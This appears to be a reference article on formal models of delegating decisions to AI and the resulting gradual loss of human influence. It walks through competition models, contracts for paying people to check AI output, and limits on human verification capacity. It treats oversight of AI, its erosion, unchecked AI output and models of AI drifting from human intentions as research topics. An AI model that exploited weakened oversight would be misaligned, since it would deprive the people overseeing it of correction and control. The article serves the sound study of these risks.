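# Which assumptions make formal models of delegation to AI predict human disempowerment

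## What a formal model of delegation to AI contains

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system make decisions that a person or organisation would otherwise make. A bank delegates when software approves loans that a loan officer used to approve, and a ministry delegates when an AI system ranks the applications its staff will read. The principal is the person, firm or state that decides whether to delegate. A formal model of delegation describes this choice mathematically, using assumptions about the drawbacks and benefits of human control for the principal and about rivals' behaviour to derive how much of an economy or a government people still run after some time.

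Economists, computer scientists and policy analysts have built formal models of delegation to AI. In some of these models, people become disempowered, meaning they lose much of their ability to steer outcomes, although nobody intends it. In others, human influence falls and then levels off, or does not fall at all. Much of the difference comes from assumptions that a reader can find and change.

### How competition could erode human influence

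Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they needed people to function. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems depend on their work. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and productive, and soldiers can refuse an order. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply removes this dependence. States that live on oil revenue already show a milder form of the effect, since they need their citizens' taxes less and can more easily ignore them.

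Competition pushes firms and states to delegate to AI. A firm that insists on strict human oversight falls behind a rival that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments. Investors prefer the rival because it can copy its AI workers for the price of computing, while a human expert takes years to train. States that keep people in charge of defence or administration face similar pressure from other states. Managers, ministers and consumers each follow their own incentives, so humans can lose influence without any AI system plotting or seizing power. Losing influence in one area then leads to further losses in others. For example, companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on lobbying for more of it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose its influence over societal systems such as the economy and the state, and might not survive the loss.

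### Why put the argument into equations

This argument depends on several quantities that prose can leave vague: how much human oversight adds to costs, whether that added cost rises with output, how much people would pay to stay in charge, and how quickly customers leave a slower firm. To write an equation, a modeller must give each quantity a value, or at least a sign. A reader can then derive the conclusion, change one assumption and see whether the conclusion still holds. Modellers call this robustness analysis.

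Even sympathetic readers have asked for a formal model of gradual disempowerment. Douglas (2025), who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, listed formal models among the follow-up work that others could take on in *Gradual disempowerment concrete research projects*. A commenter replied that they could not hold in their head a coherent model that matched the paper's claims. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks for a formal framework that clearly defines the process, even for military AI alone.

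Critics have a different reason to want a formal model. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh in a related scenario of accumulating harms, include only feedback that makes matters worse. In these scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. The objection is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and coordinate. They answer that pressure on one system spills into the others, so that a state trying to protect workers meets companies lobbying against the protection. But whether resistance stops the slide depends on its strength relative to competitive pressure, which neither side estimates. A modeller has to put both into the same equation or openly leave resistance out.

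However, a model of competition tests only part of the argument. Douglas wrote that some readers had reduced the paper to a claim about competition, which misses other forces. Societies already contain influence-seeking patterns that operate without competitive pressure, and a technology can lead people to harm themselves with no competitive benefit to anyone, as certain drugs do. If competition were the only cause, a government strong enough to regulate it everywhere would solve the problem. A derivation also shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and measurement is needed to determine whether those assumptions describe a real economy.

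### The assumptions a model has to state

A model must specify who delegates and whose influence counts. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, stress that control is relative, so one group can have it in the same situation where another has lost it. When a company's board replaces its managers with AI, the managers lose control of the company and the board may gain some. A model that counts the board's influence can therefore give the opposite answer about the same company from one that counts the managers' influence.

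Human oversight of AI has a fixed cost and a unit cost. The fixed cost, which includes a trained review team, a control room and the records an auditor needs, stays the same however much the firm produces. The unit cost is the extra cost of overseeing each decision or unit of output, such as paying a doctor for the ten minutes spent checking each automated diagnosis. Law affects both. Kulveit and colleagues note that human labour comes with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI systems carry few equivalent charges. The cost figures in a model may therefore partly reflect tax rather than technology.

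Principals may also value control for its own sake. The control premium is what a principal would give up to keep making a decision, apart from any effect on the result. It is positive for a pilot who still wants to land the plane while accepting that the autopilot lands better, and negative for a manager who is glad to be rid of a decision. Customers' tastes are a separate part of the model because they determine whether a human-run business can charge more than an AI-run one.

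The model must also specify what happens to a principal that pays for human control when its rivals do not. The principal may lose customers slowly, lose everything to the leader if the leader takes the whole prize, or keep a niche, a part of the market in which human-run activities survive despite higher costs. Whether competition reduces safety is also an assumption. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how AI could cause a permanent catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that it does not always do so, because liability rules, coordination between rivals, or the commercial benefits of a reliable product can change the outcome.

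Reversibility is easy to overlook because a model can run without specifying it. Some models let the principal take a decision back freely. Others include a reversal cost, a one-off penalty for returning a delegated activity to human control, which may rise as people forget how to do the work. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) model how human capability and the amount of delegation affect each other. They assume that learning requires practice and some existing capability, and that disuse causes forgetting. They calibrate the model to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, and find that it has a critical threshold. Without the forgetting assumption, a model would lack this mechanism for making delegation hard to undo.

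Elections, courts, regulators and property law determine what people can do about an outcome they dislike. A modeller can fix these institutions from outside the model (exogenous) or let them change with what happens inside it (endogenous). *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an endpoint at which people keep their votes and their formal authority while actual power has moved elsewhere. A model that assumes a vote always has the force it has today cannot reach that endpoint. Douglas similarly objects that many existing models take property rights and other foundations of society for granted, and suggests treating these as fluid, along with currency, legal rights, human preferences and norms against aggression.

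### Measuring influence, and telling a loss from a permanent loss

The measure of influence is the hardest item to specify. Chin and colleagues found that writers on loss of control seldom define control. Their own definition is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, people in control can revise their goals, sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, with enough capacity to cope when something gets in the way. The people and machines they rely on also have goals that fit reasonably well with theirs. The definition does not include command over AI systems, so a society could lose control of its food supply because AI disrupted it, without any AI system gaining control of anything. Control also has levels, so a town might lose its say over bus timetables but keep its say over the budget.

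For Sienicki and Sienicki, permanent disempowerment requires both that people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and that no realistic means of restoring it remains. Delegation alone establishes neither condition, because people who have delegated a great deal may still have the right to overrule the system, a replacement for it, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore distinguish the level of human agency at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the probability that people avoid permanent loss, given that some hazardous process is under way. Agency can be low in a year when the prospects of regaining it are good. Even if people have not recovered their influence by some date, a claim that the loss is permanent still needs a reason why the routes back would stay closed. Many models of delegation run only to an endpoint,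 and a model that doesn't treat reversal can establish at most a loss of influence.

Employment and the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, can also fall without people losing control. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the US labour share has stayed near 60% for over a century, and they expect full automation to drive it towards zero. In a country where AI does all the work, the labour share is zero, but people may still be in charge if an elected parliament decides what the AI produces and who receives it. People can also decide very little in a country with full employment, where the labour share may be high, if every worker carries out instructions from an AI scheduler that nobody can overrule. Kulveit and colleagues connect labour share to control because wages fund consumer choice, workers can strike, and governments that tax wages need wage earners. A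 model that predicts a falling labour share has to add these causal links before it can predict a loss of control.

A measure of disempowerment based on household income would miss what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich through capital ownership or government payments while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. It would detect only absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks prosperous.

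Researchers have proposed several measures that come closer to measuring control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, would track how many humans belong to the coalitions that can decide an issue. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, measures the value a person can still secure by their own choices. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) builds a metric of individual human power into the AI system's objective, so that the system aims to increase that power and spread it fairly. These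 measures can give conflicting results for the same society, and none is standard.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in people's conversations with AI models and distinguishes it from deference, because a person who follows good advice has not necessarily lost anything. It treats gradual disempowerment across a whole society as a more structural and permanent condition. Evidence about individual users therefore does not carry over directly to the formal models, most of which concern firms, states or entire economies.

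### A baseline example

The example below is an illustration written for this reference, not taken from any published model. It has five symbols and uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| F | Fixed cost of oversight, per period | 100 |
| m | Unit cost of oversight | 1 |
| q | Output per period | 100 |
| v | Control premium, per period | 150 or 250 |
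| r | Factor that multiplies the ratio of human-run to AI-run output each period | 0.9 |

F and m are extra costs compared with letting AI run the same activity, after allowing for any difference in the quality of the results. Keeping people in charge then costs F + mq per period, and the principal delegates when

F + mq > v.

With the values in the table, the cost is 100 + 1 × 100 = 200. A principal with v = 150 prefers the money, so it delegates, while one with v = 250 pays the 200 and keeps control. Solving the rule for output shows that, at these costs, the first principal keeps control only if output is 50 or less, and the second only if it is 150 or less.

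So far each principal decides alone. To add competition, suppose that human-run activities, in which people still make or effectively check the decisions, sell in the same market as AI-run activities, which grow faster. The influence share is the fraction of total output that comes from human-run activities. It starts at 90%, so the ratio of human-run to AI-run output starts at 9. Each period this ratio is multiplied by a factor r, which is less than 1, so after t periods it equals 9 × rᵗ. The influence share is then the ratio divided by one plus the ratio.

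| Period | Ratio of human-run to AI-run output | Influence share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 90% |
| 10 | 3.14 | 76% |
| 20 | 1.09 | 52% |
| 30 | 0.38 | 28% |
| 40 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 4% |

Human-run output falls below half of the total after about 21 periods. A smaller AI-run sector at the start only delays this, to about 44 periods if the initial human-run share is 99%. As long as r stays below 1 and some AI-run activity exists, the human-run share approaches zero.

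People in this economy need not feel poorer. If human-run output grows by 2% per period, it is 2.7 times its original size after 50 periods, and a firm that keeps people in charge could report growth in every period. Over the same 50 periods, AI-run output grows more than five hundredfold. This is the simplest arithmetical form of relative disempowerment, in Kulveit and colleagues' sense.

The influence share is easy to compute but crude, because it weights a bakery and a central bank by their output alone. Humans may still have firm control of the economy if their last 4% includes the legislature, the courts and the people who can switch the AI off, but probably not if it consists of restaurants and craft workshops. The baseline also doesn't show whether disempowerment would be permanent, because it includes no reversal cost and no institutions.

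Arguments about delegation often confuse the control premium v, which governs what a principal chooses, with the competition factor r, which governs whether that choice survives in the market. The principal with v = 250 never delegates in the baseline, but its share of the economy still shrinks. Raising its v to 1,000 would not change this, because willingness to pay for control brings in no customers. If the principal is a family firm whose owners like to run things themselves, they pay the 200 each period out of profit, while a rival that has delegated can spend the same 200 on lower prices or a new plant. Principals may also delegate without competitive pressure. When r = 1, human control carries no competitive penalty, but the principal with v = 150 still hands over its decisions because it prefers the money.

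*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a biological version of the same split. Each person inherits a probability of choosing to live independently of AI. In a normal generation, AI-dependent people have one offspring each and independent people have slightly fewer, 1 − c, where c is the reproductive penalty for independence. When the AI fails, only independent people reproduce. Selection therefore preserves some independence if failures happen often enough, but it may not preserve enough for effective control of AI, especially when failures are rare, regardless of what any individual would have chosen. The penalty c works much as r does in the baseline, while occasional failures favor independence.

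One experiment bears directly on whether r is below 1 in real markets. In *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), some participants designed computer games with an AI coding agent and others bought them, across three studies with 1,025 people. Games that the AI designed on its own did better than games by human producers, including professional creatives, and the producers did not expect this. Telling buyers that a human had designed a game did not make them willing to pay more for it. For r to be below 1, human producers must lack both better products and loyal buyers who would offset their higher costs, and in this market they lacked both. But the experiment covers one kind of product and compares sales rather than growth over many periods, so it indicates whether r is above or below 1 but not its value. Buyers of a computer game also have little reason to care who made the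 decisions behind it, and the same people might feel differently about a court ruling or a medical diagnosis.

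## The cost of paying people to check AI: Bastani and Cachon's contract model

In the baseline, overseeing output q costs F + mq, or F/q + m per unit. With F = 100 and m = 1, F/q shrinks as output grows, while m stays at 1.

| Output q | Fixed cost per unit, F/q | Unit cost, m | Total per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |

A review team and audit records are a fixed cost. A clinic that reads 10 scans a day struggles to pay it, while a hospital that reads 1,000 can spread it over many more scans, so it mainly burdens small human-run activities. The unit cost does not shrink with volume, because each extra scan takes up more of a doctor's time.

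The baseline also keeps m at 1 no matter how good the AI becomes. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School dropped that assumption in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). In their model, getting a person to check AI output costs more as the AI becomes more accurate.

### Why accurate AI makes checking expensive

The paradox arises because the firm can't see whether a worker made the effort to check the AI's output or passed it on unread. The firm does learn whether the final output was correct, and it bases pay on that.

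Suppose that a check costs the worker 1 in time and attention, and always finds and corrects an error. The AI errs with probability p. The firm pays a bonus R for each correct output and nothing for an incorrect one. A worker who checks is always right and ends up with R − 1. A worker who doesn't check is right whenever the AI is, and so expects (1 − p)R. Checking pays only if

R − 1 ≥ (1 − p)R, which means R ≥ 1/p.

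The bonus must be at least 10 when the AI errs on 10% of tasks, 100 at 1%, and 1,000 at 0.1%. Checked output is always correct, so the firm pays this bonus on every task.

The worker's effort still costs only 1. The rest of the bonus is a rent, or income beyond the cost of the effort, and it arises because pay can't fall below zero. If the firm could fine the worker 1/p for each error, a wage of 1 would be enough, but at an error rate of 0.1%, each fine would be 1,000 times the wage.

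*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version of Bastani and Cachon's result. In its model, workers choose any effort level e between 0 and 1. If they care only about average pay, and pay is linear in the number of correct outputs, the expected payment per task must be at least C/p, where C depends on how much effort the firm wants. In the simplest specification, a worker catches an AI error with probability e, at a cost of e²/2. Sustaining an effort of 0.8 then requires a bonus of 0.8/p, which is 8, 80 and 800 at the three error rates above.

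Random spot checks don't reduce the firm's average payment. If the firm inspects one output in ten and pays a bonus only on those, the bonus has to be ten times larger, so the average stays the same. The AI is usually right on the inspected tasks too, so a worker who did nothing usually passes.

Yin and colleagues also consider more elaborate rules, such as a bonus that jumps at a high accuracy score, and show that the expected payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero. However, their lower bound for the same kind of worker is proportional to log(1/p), which rises much more slowly than 1/p. Their proof applies one payment rule at every error rate, and a firm that redesigns its rule as the AI improves can pay less. Suppose it pays a single bonus for a batch of 100 tasks, only if every output is correct. At an error rate of 1%, a worker who skips every check has a 37% chance of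 a flawless batch, and a bonus of about 158, or 1.6 per task instead of 100, is enough to make full checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 0.1%, the batch has to grow to about 1,000 tasks to keep the payment per task that low. The firm must also eventually learn whether every output was correct, and a conscientious worker who misses one error loses the pay for the whole batch.

### What the firm does instead

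A firm that finds checking too expensive can run the AI unchecked or have a person do the task without AI. To compare these options, suppose that the AI is free, each uncorrected error costs the firm 5,000, and the person does the task correctly for 20. These numbers are invented. The table gives the firm's expected cost per task.

| AI error rate | Human checks AI | AI alone | No AI | Cheapest |
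|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 500 | 20 | Human checks AI |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 20 | No AI |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 5 | 20 | AI alone |

If the firm could observe effort, it would pay 1 for a check, and checking would be cheapest in all three rows. Because it can't, it moves from checked AI to manual work and then to unchecked AI as the error rate falls. It would also choose an AI with a 10% error rate, where its best option costs 10, over one with a 1% error rate, where its best option costs 20. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, lists the same responses in Bastani and Cachon's work: firms may limit or delay advanced AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a 2020 model that also has this last idea, in which organisations may hold back investment in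 AI reliability so that workers keep gathering information.

The paradox can therefore keep people doing the work for a while. At a 1% error rate, the firm in the example has people do the whole task, though a better contract would lead it to use AI. The firm replaces them only when the AI becomes accurate enough for the firm to accept its errors.

Wages are a poor guide to this change. As the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, a checker's pay rises from 10 to 20, and below 5% the firm no longer employs checkers. Colliard and Zhao's *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (2025) finds a similar effect in a model of investment firms. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, which raises the worker's rent. In this model, AI can raise both rents and the demand for labour.

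### Paying for caught errors

Paying for accuracy rewards a worker equally for correcting the AI and for passing on an output that was already right. Suppose the firm instead pays only when the worker catches an AI error. The bonus B must satisfy pB ≥ 1, so the smallest sufficient bonus is again 1/p. But the firm now pays it only on the fraction p of tasks where the AI was wrong, so the expected payment is p × 1/p = 1 per task. At an error rate of 1%, the firm pays a bonus of 100 about once in every 100 tasks, instead of on every task.

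This contract works only if the firm can verify the errors that workers report. Otherwise a worker could collect bonuses by reporting errors in correct outputs. Pay also becomes very uneven as the AI improves. At an error rate of 0.1%, a worker goes about 1,000 tasks between bonuses, and most people would want extra pay for that risk.

Yin and colleagues propose a scheme they call sentinel auditing, in which the firm deliberately shows the worker a wrong AI output on a small random fraction ρ of tasks. The firm already knows the right answers to these tasks and pays a bonus b for each one the worker corrects. The worker can't tell which tasks have planted errors, so they have a reason to check them all. In the simplest specification, a worker who cares only about average pay exerts effort equal to ρ × b, which doesn't depend on the AI's own error rate.

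In the example where a check costs 1, planting errors on 5% of tasks requires a bonus of 20, so the expected payment is 0.05 × 20 = 1 per task at any AI error rate. The worker receives a bonus about once every 20 tasks, much more steadily than if it depended on real errors. The firm loses some useful work, because 5 of every 100 tasks only confirm answers it already had. Spread over the other 95, the payment is about 1.05 per task, plus the cost of preparing the planted tasks.

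Workers who learn to recognise planted errors can save their effort for those tasks. To prevent this, Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's real past mistakes, which have no artificial pattern but are limited in number. The firm can also alter correct outputs, which is easier in bulk but works only if the changes resemble the AI's natural mistakes. When the output is a number, even a careful worker may accept a small change, while a large one may be obvious. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated workers who behave as the model assumes, and real workers might be better at spotting the planted tasks. In the simulations, the scheme cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% on data from a 2020 post-election survey and about 70% on protein data, compared with other ways of collecting labels.

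Predictable errors also make checking cheaper. Suppose an AI errs on 1% of tasks overall, but all its errors fall in a recognisable tenth of the tasks, where it errs 10% of the time. The firm can send only that tenth to a human. Even with pay for accuracy, the bonus is then 10 on each task sent, or 1 per task averaged over all tasks, instead of 100. Knowledge at Wharton therefore recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon calls knowing when to let AI take a task a "third skill", alongside reviewing its output and fixing it. He also recommends making inspection faster. Under pay for accuracy, though, the cost of a check has to fall tenfold each time the error rate does to keep the payment the same.

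All these contracts depend on someone eventually knowing the right answer. A hospital can find out whether a scan showed a tumour, but it can't plant an error in a decision about which patients should have priority, because people disagree about what the right decision would be. The contract model therefore covers people's ability to correct mistakes but not their say over what the AI is for, which a checker may lack even after catching every planted error.

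### Workers who decide how much to check

In Bastani and Cachon's model, the firm decides whether to use AI, but in many workplaces the worker decides, for example when an analyst chooses whether to have a chatbot draft a report. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model the worker's choice in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. The worker picks a probability d of delegating the task and a level of checking effort s, both between 0 and 1. A worker who detects an AI error redoes the task by hand.

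For any given amount of checking, the worker's utility is linear in d, so the worker delegates everything if the slope is positive and nothing if it is negative. A small difference in ability can reverse the slope and move the worker from one extreme to the other.

With the parameters that Huang and colleagues use for illustration, a small difference in a worker's ability to catch the AI's errors can change whether the worker delegates. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. For a fast worker, doing the task by hand takes an effort of 1. If checking takes an effort of 0.76 and would catch 34.7% of the AI's errors, this worker's better choice is to do everything by hand, but at 35.4% it is to delegate everything and check it.

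Suppose a slow worker needs 3 units of effort to do the task by hand and is so poor at spotting errors that checking isn't worth the effort. Delegating without checking raises the worker's own utility by 1.6, because the saved effort outweighs the extra failures. The institution cares more about failures and less about effort, so the value it gets from the worker falls from 6.6 to 4.9. This happens even though nobody is careless or mistaken about the AI. The fast worker who delegates still runs the activity, in the sense that a person effectively checks the decisions, but the slow worker no longer does.

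The sharp switch depends on the assumption of linearity. If each additional task were harder to delegate than the last, a worker could settle on delegating only some of the work. An organisation also employs people with a range of abilities, so total delegation may rise smoothly even if each person switches abruptly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* therefore gives a reason to expect sudden changes in individuals or in very uniform workforces. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) derives a similar jump, in which human effort drops abruptly once the AI's reliability passes a threshold.

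### How much people check in practice

Experiments support the first step of the argument, that people try less when the AI seems reliable. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people reduced their effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. The best policy automated the confident cases and showed people the AI's prediction on the uncertain ones, but it did almost no better than having people judge the uncertain cases without the prediction. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) discusses an earlier experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. According to Ethan Mollick's summary, which Collins quotes, recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

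Besides lack of effort, errors in reasoning can keep people from using AI well. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative also describes a study of hundreds of professional radiologists by Alex Moehring and collaborators. Access to an AI tool left the radiologists' average performance about the same, although the AI alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them. They responded to the AI but gave it too little weight and overlooked that it often used the same information they did. A larger bonus might make them examine scans more carefully without correcting these errors.

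In *AI Agents and Higher-Order Work*, Sarkar studied software developers on the coding platform Cursor and found that AI agents shifted their effort from writing code to supervising it. Developers used agents more where the output was easier to verify, which suggests that the difficulty of checking affects what people delegate. These findings are consistent with the direction the models predict. But the 1/p payment is theoretical, and the findings don't show how much it would cost to restore full attention.

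Checkers must also stay skilled enough to catch errors, and this can get harder as AI improves. In the model in *The Institutional Window* (2026), people build skill when they work on cases where the AI fails and lose it when they rely on the AI. If they learn and forget at equal rates, they must handle 91% of cases themselves to keep their skill when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 99% when it fails 1% of the time. The paper's calibration for radiology also puts the share above 90%. These high figures assume that checking a correct output teaches nothing. If it teaches half as much as diagnosing a failure, the required shares fall to about 65% and 66%, so the AI's reliability hardly matters. In the model, the required share rises with reliability unless checking a correct output teaches exactly as much as diagnosing a failure, but the size of the increase depends heavily on how much checking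 teaches.

### Which costs drive people out

Under pay for accuracy, the baseline's unit cost m becomes 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. The baseline principal with a control premium of 250 kept control because oversight cost only 200. At an error rate of 10%, oversight costs 100 + 10 × 100 = 1,100, so the principal delegates. At 0.1%, it costs 100,100. As the error rate falls, the cost of oversight eventually exceeds any fixed control premium, and larger output raises that cost further. With pay for caught errors, m returns to about 1 and the same principal keeps control.

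Even with an ideal contract, a firm that cares only about money stops checking AI once errors are rare enough, because each check saves less as the error rate falls. In the example where an error costs 5,000, a check saves the firm 5,000p on average, where p is the error rate. Under pay for accuracy, a check costs 1/p, so the firm prefers it to unchecked AI only while the error rate is above about 1.4%. Under an ideal contract, a check costs 1 and remains worthwhile down to an error rate of 0.02%. Below that, people stay in charge only if the principal or the customers are willing to pay for checks anyway, or the law requires them.

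If the cost of checking each unit of output rises as AI improves, it drives out human-run activities of every size. If that unit cost stays constant, human-run activities have a permanent cost disadvantage, but they can survive if customers or owners value human control at least that much. A fixed cost that doesn't depend on output drives out small activities but leaves large ones almost unaffected, provided there are enough qualified people to do the checking.

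## Human checking that cannot keep pace with AI output: the model of Catalini, Hui and Wu

A good contract can make people check AI output carefully, but it can't give them more time to do it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini of MIT, Xiang Hui of Washington University and Jane Wu of UCLA, models this limit. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can work with broad autonomy across many tasks. In the model, AI takes over more and more tasks, but people can check only some of them. Firms use the unchecked output anyway, because much of the harm from its errors falls on others.

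### The cost of automating a task and the cost of checking it

Catalini and colleagues rank all the tasks in an economy from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. Having AI do task i costs

c_A = i / K,

where K combines computing power with the knowledge AI can draw on. A firm automates the task when c_A is below the human wage w, so the automated share of tasks is w × K, up to a maximum of 1.

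Checking the output costs

c_H = w × t / S,

where t is the time that passes before anyone can tell whether the output was right, and S is the checker's experience. A compiler reports a coding error in milliseconds, while an investment in a start-up may take ten years to prove good or bad. A long wait makes checking expensive even if the review takes an hour, because the checker stays responsible until the result comes in. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often predict the result. The firm checks the task only if c_H is below B, the most it will pay for a check.

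The measurability gap is the share of tasks that firms automate minus the share they can afford to check. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that firms can both automate and afford to check.

In an invented example, w and B both equal 1, S equals 5, and t equals 10i years, so tasks that are harder to automate also take longer to show results. A check then costs 2i, and firms can afford to check only the half of tasks that are easiest to automate.

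| K | Experience S | Automated | Affordable to check | Measurability gap | Verifiable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 40% | 50% | −10 points | 40% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 50% |
| 1 or more | 5 | 100% | 50% | 50 points | 50% |
| 1 or more | 4 | 100% | 40% | 60 points | 40% |

The main results depend on how K and S grow. K rises with computing power, without limit, and Catalini and colleagues expect automation costs to fall exponentially. S can't keep up, because people build experience only by spending time on work or simulated practice, and that experience fades at a rate d. Even if people spent all their time on work and practice, S would never exceed 1/d. Automation also lowers S by taking away work that people learn from.

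The gap can be zero even when nobody checks any AI output. This happens if firms automate one half of all tasks and can afford to check only the other half. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the danger comes from automated tasks that nobody can afford to check, but they use the gap in their later equations because they expect it to rise with the share of such tasks.

### When output outgrows the checkers

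In these equations, a firm compares the price of one check with its budget, regardless of how much output AI produces. The verifiable share therefore levels off once firms have automated everything, at 50% in the example. Later in the paper, Catalini and colleagues argue, without equations, that AI output will outgrow oversight until the verifiable share falls to zero. This stronger claim requires the assumption that total checking capacity is limited.

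Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, supplies one. Machines can check a fraction a of the output at any volume, and people check as much of the rest as they have time for:

checked share = a + (1 − a) × (human capacity / capacity needed to check everything).

Suppose people can check all the output today, AI output doubles every year, and human checking capacity grows by 5% a year.

| Year | Checked share if a = 0 | Checked share if a = 20% |
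|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 53% | 62% |
| 2 | 28% | 42% |
| 3 | 14% | 32% |
| 4 | 8% | 26% |
| 5 | 4% | 23% |

If machines can check everything, the share stays at 100%.

The 5% figure is only an illustration, and organisations can sometimes expand capacity much faster. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose by 60% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled in the first year of a rule requiring authors to review other people's papers. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, grew by only 32%, so each handled about 14 submissions instead of 12. Gan found that ICLR papers have received about four reviews each since 2021, although reviews have become shorter since 2022 and reviewers less confident.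 The conference found enough reviewers, but they may have checked papers less thoroughly.

### Why firms use output that nobody has checked

Suppose a task costs 1 if a person does it and 0.2 if AI does, and checking the AI's output costs another 1.5. Unchecked errors cause an average harm of 2 per task, of which the firm pays a quarter. Unchecked AI therefore costs the firm 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, so the firm chooses it over the person. Counting everyone's losses, the task now costs 2.2 instead of 1. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* describes the same problem in software, where AI writes more code than anyone can review and companies often ship it unreviewed.

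Catalini and colleagues call the total damage the "Trojan Horse" externality, because the output looks useful until the harm appears. Its size is

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L,

where L is the amount of AI labour, s is the share of it that people can verify, and τ is alignment, or how closely the AI's goals match what people want, from 0 to 1. With 100 units of AI labour, half of it unverified, and alignment of 0.8, X is 10. The model subtracts X from the output available for consumption and investment.

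Alignment also depends on human effort. It settles at

τ = T / (T + η × gap),

where T is the time people spend on oversight and η is how quickly AI drifts from human intentions when nobody checks it. With η = 1 and a gap of 0.5, alignment settles at 17% if people spend a tenth of their time on oversight, and at 50% if they spend half.

An extra unit of AI labour adds P × s to output, where P is the value of one verified unit, and wastes (1 − τ)(1 − s). It is worth deploying if

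P × s > (1 − τ)(1 − s).

If P = 1 and people can verify half the output, this holds at any alignment above zero. If they can verify only 4%, alignment must exceed about 96%. In the "Hollow Economy", alignment falls below this threshold. Measured output keeps growing, but X also grows until it crowds out consumption and investment. In the "Augmented Economy", alignment stays above the threshold and verified output grows, because people expand what they can verify faster than computing power lowers the cost of automation.

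The threshold is this high partly because unverified output adds nothing to production in the model, even when it is correct, as with a good translation that nobody checked. In Restrepo's growth model, which Catalini, Hui and Wu dispute, output can instead grow with computing power alone. If unverified but aligned work counted at full value, the threshold in the 4% case would fall from 96% to 48%.

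Catalini and colleagues describe the hollow and augmented economies as two states that an economy can converge to, and leave the full mathematics to a later version. In their core equations, however, any fixed amount of computing power, practice and oversight leads to a single outcome. More practice rebuilds experience and more oversight rebuilds alignment, however low they have fallen. The core model can therefore predict a large loss of human control, but nothing in it would make the loss permanent.

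### Tools that let each person check more

The paper models better tools as a shorter wait t or a higher effective S. In the example, a tool that halves t makes every task permanently affordable to check. If total capacity is limited, such an improvement only delays the shortfall. If AI output doubles each year and capacity grows by 5%, a one-off tenfold increase in what each person can check delays the shortfall by about three and a half years. To prevent it, tools would have to raise the amount each person can check by 90% every year. If they raised it by 50% a year, people could check 30% of the output after five years, compared with 4% without better tools.

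Better-trained checkers can make checks more expensive because, as Catalini and colleagues note, experts' pay may rise faster than their speed. If a checker with four times the experience works four times as fast but earns eight times as much, each check costs twice as much. When Catalini and colleagues show that training expands checking, they hold the wage fixed.

Some checking needs almost no human time. A computer can verify a proof that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested AI agents on real software problems and found that requiring a proof changed the amount of text they processed by less than 6% when they already had a specification. Someone still has to check that the specification describes what people want. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that this work grows in proportion to the size of the task whenever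 a fixed share of the decisions is new, because the AI can't use past examples to infer what people want in those decisions.

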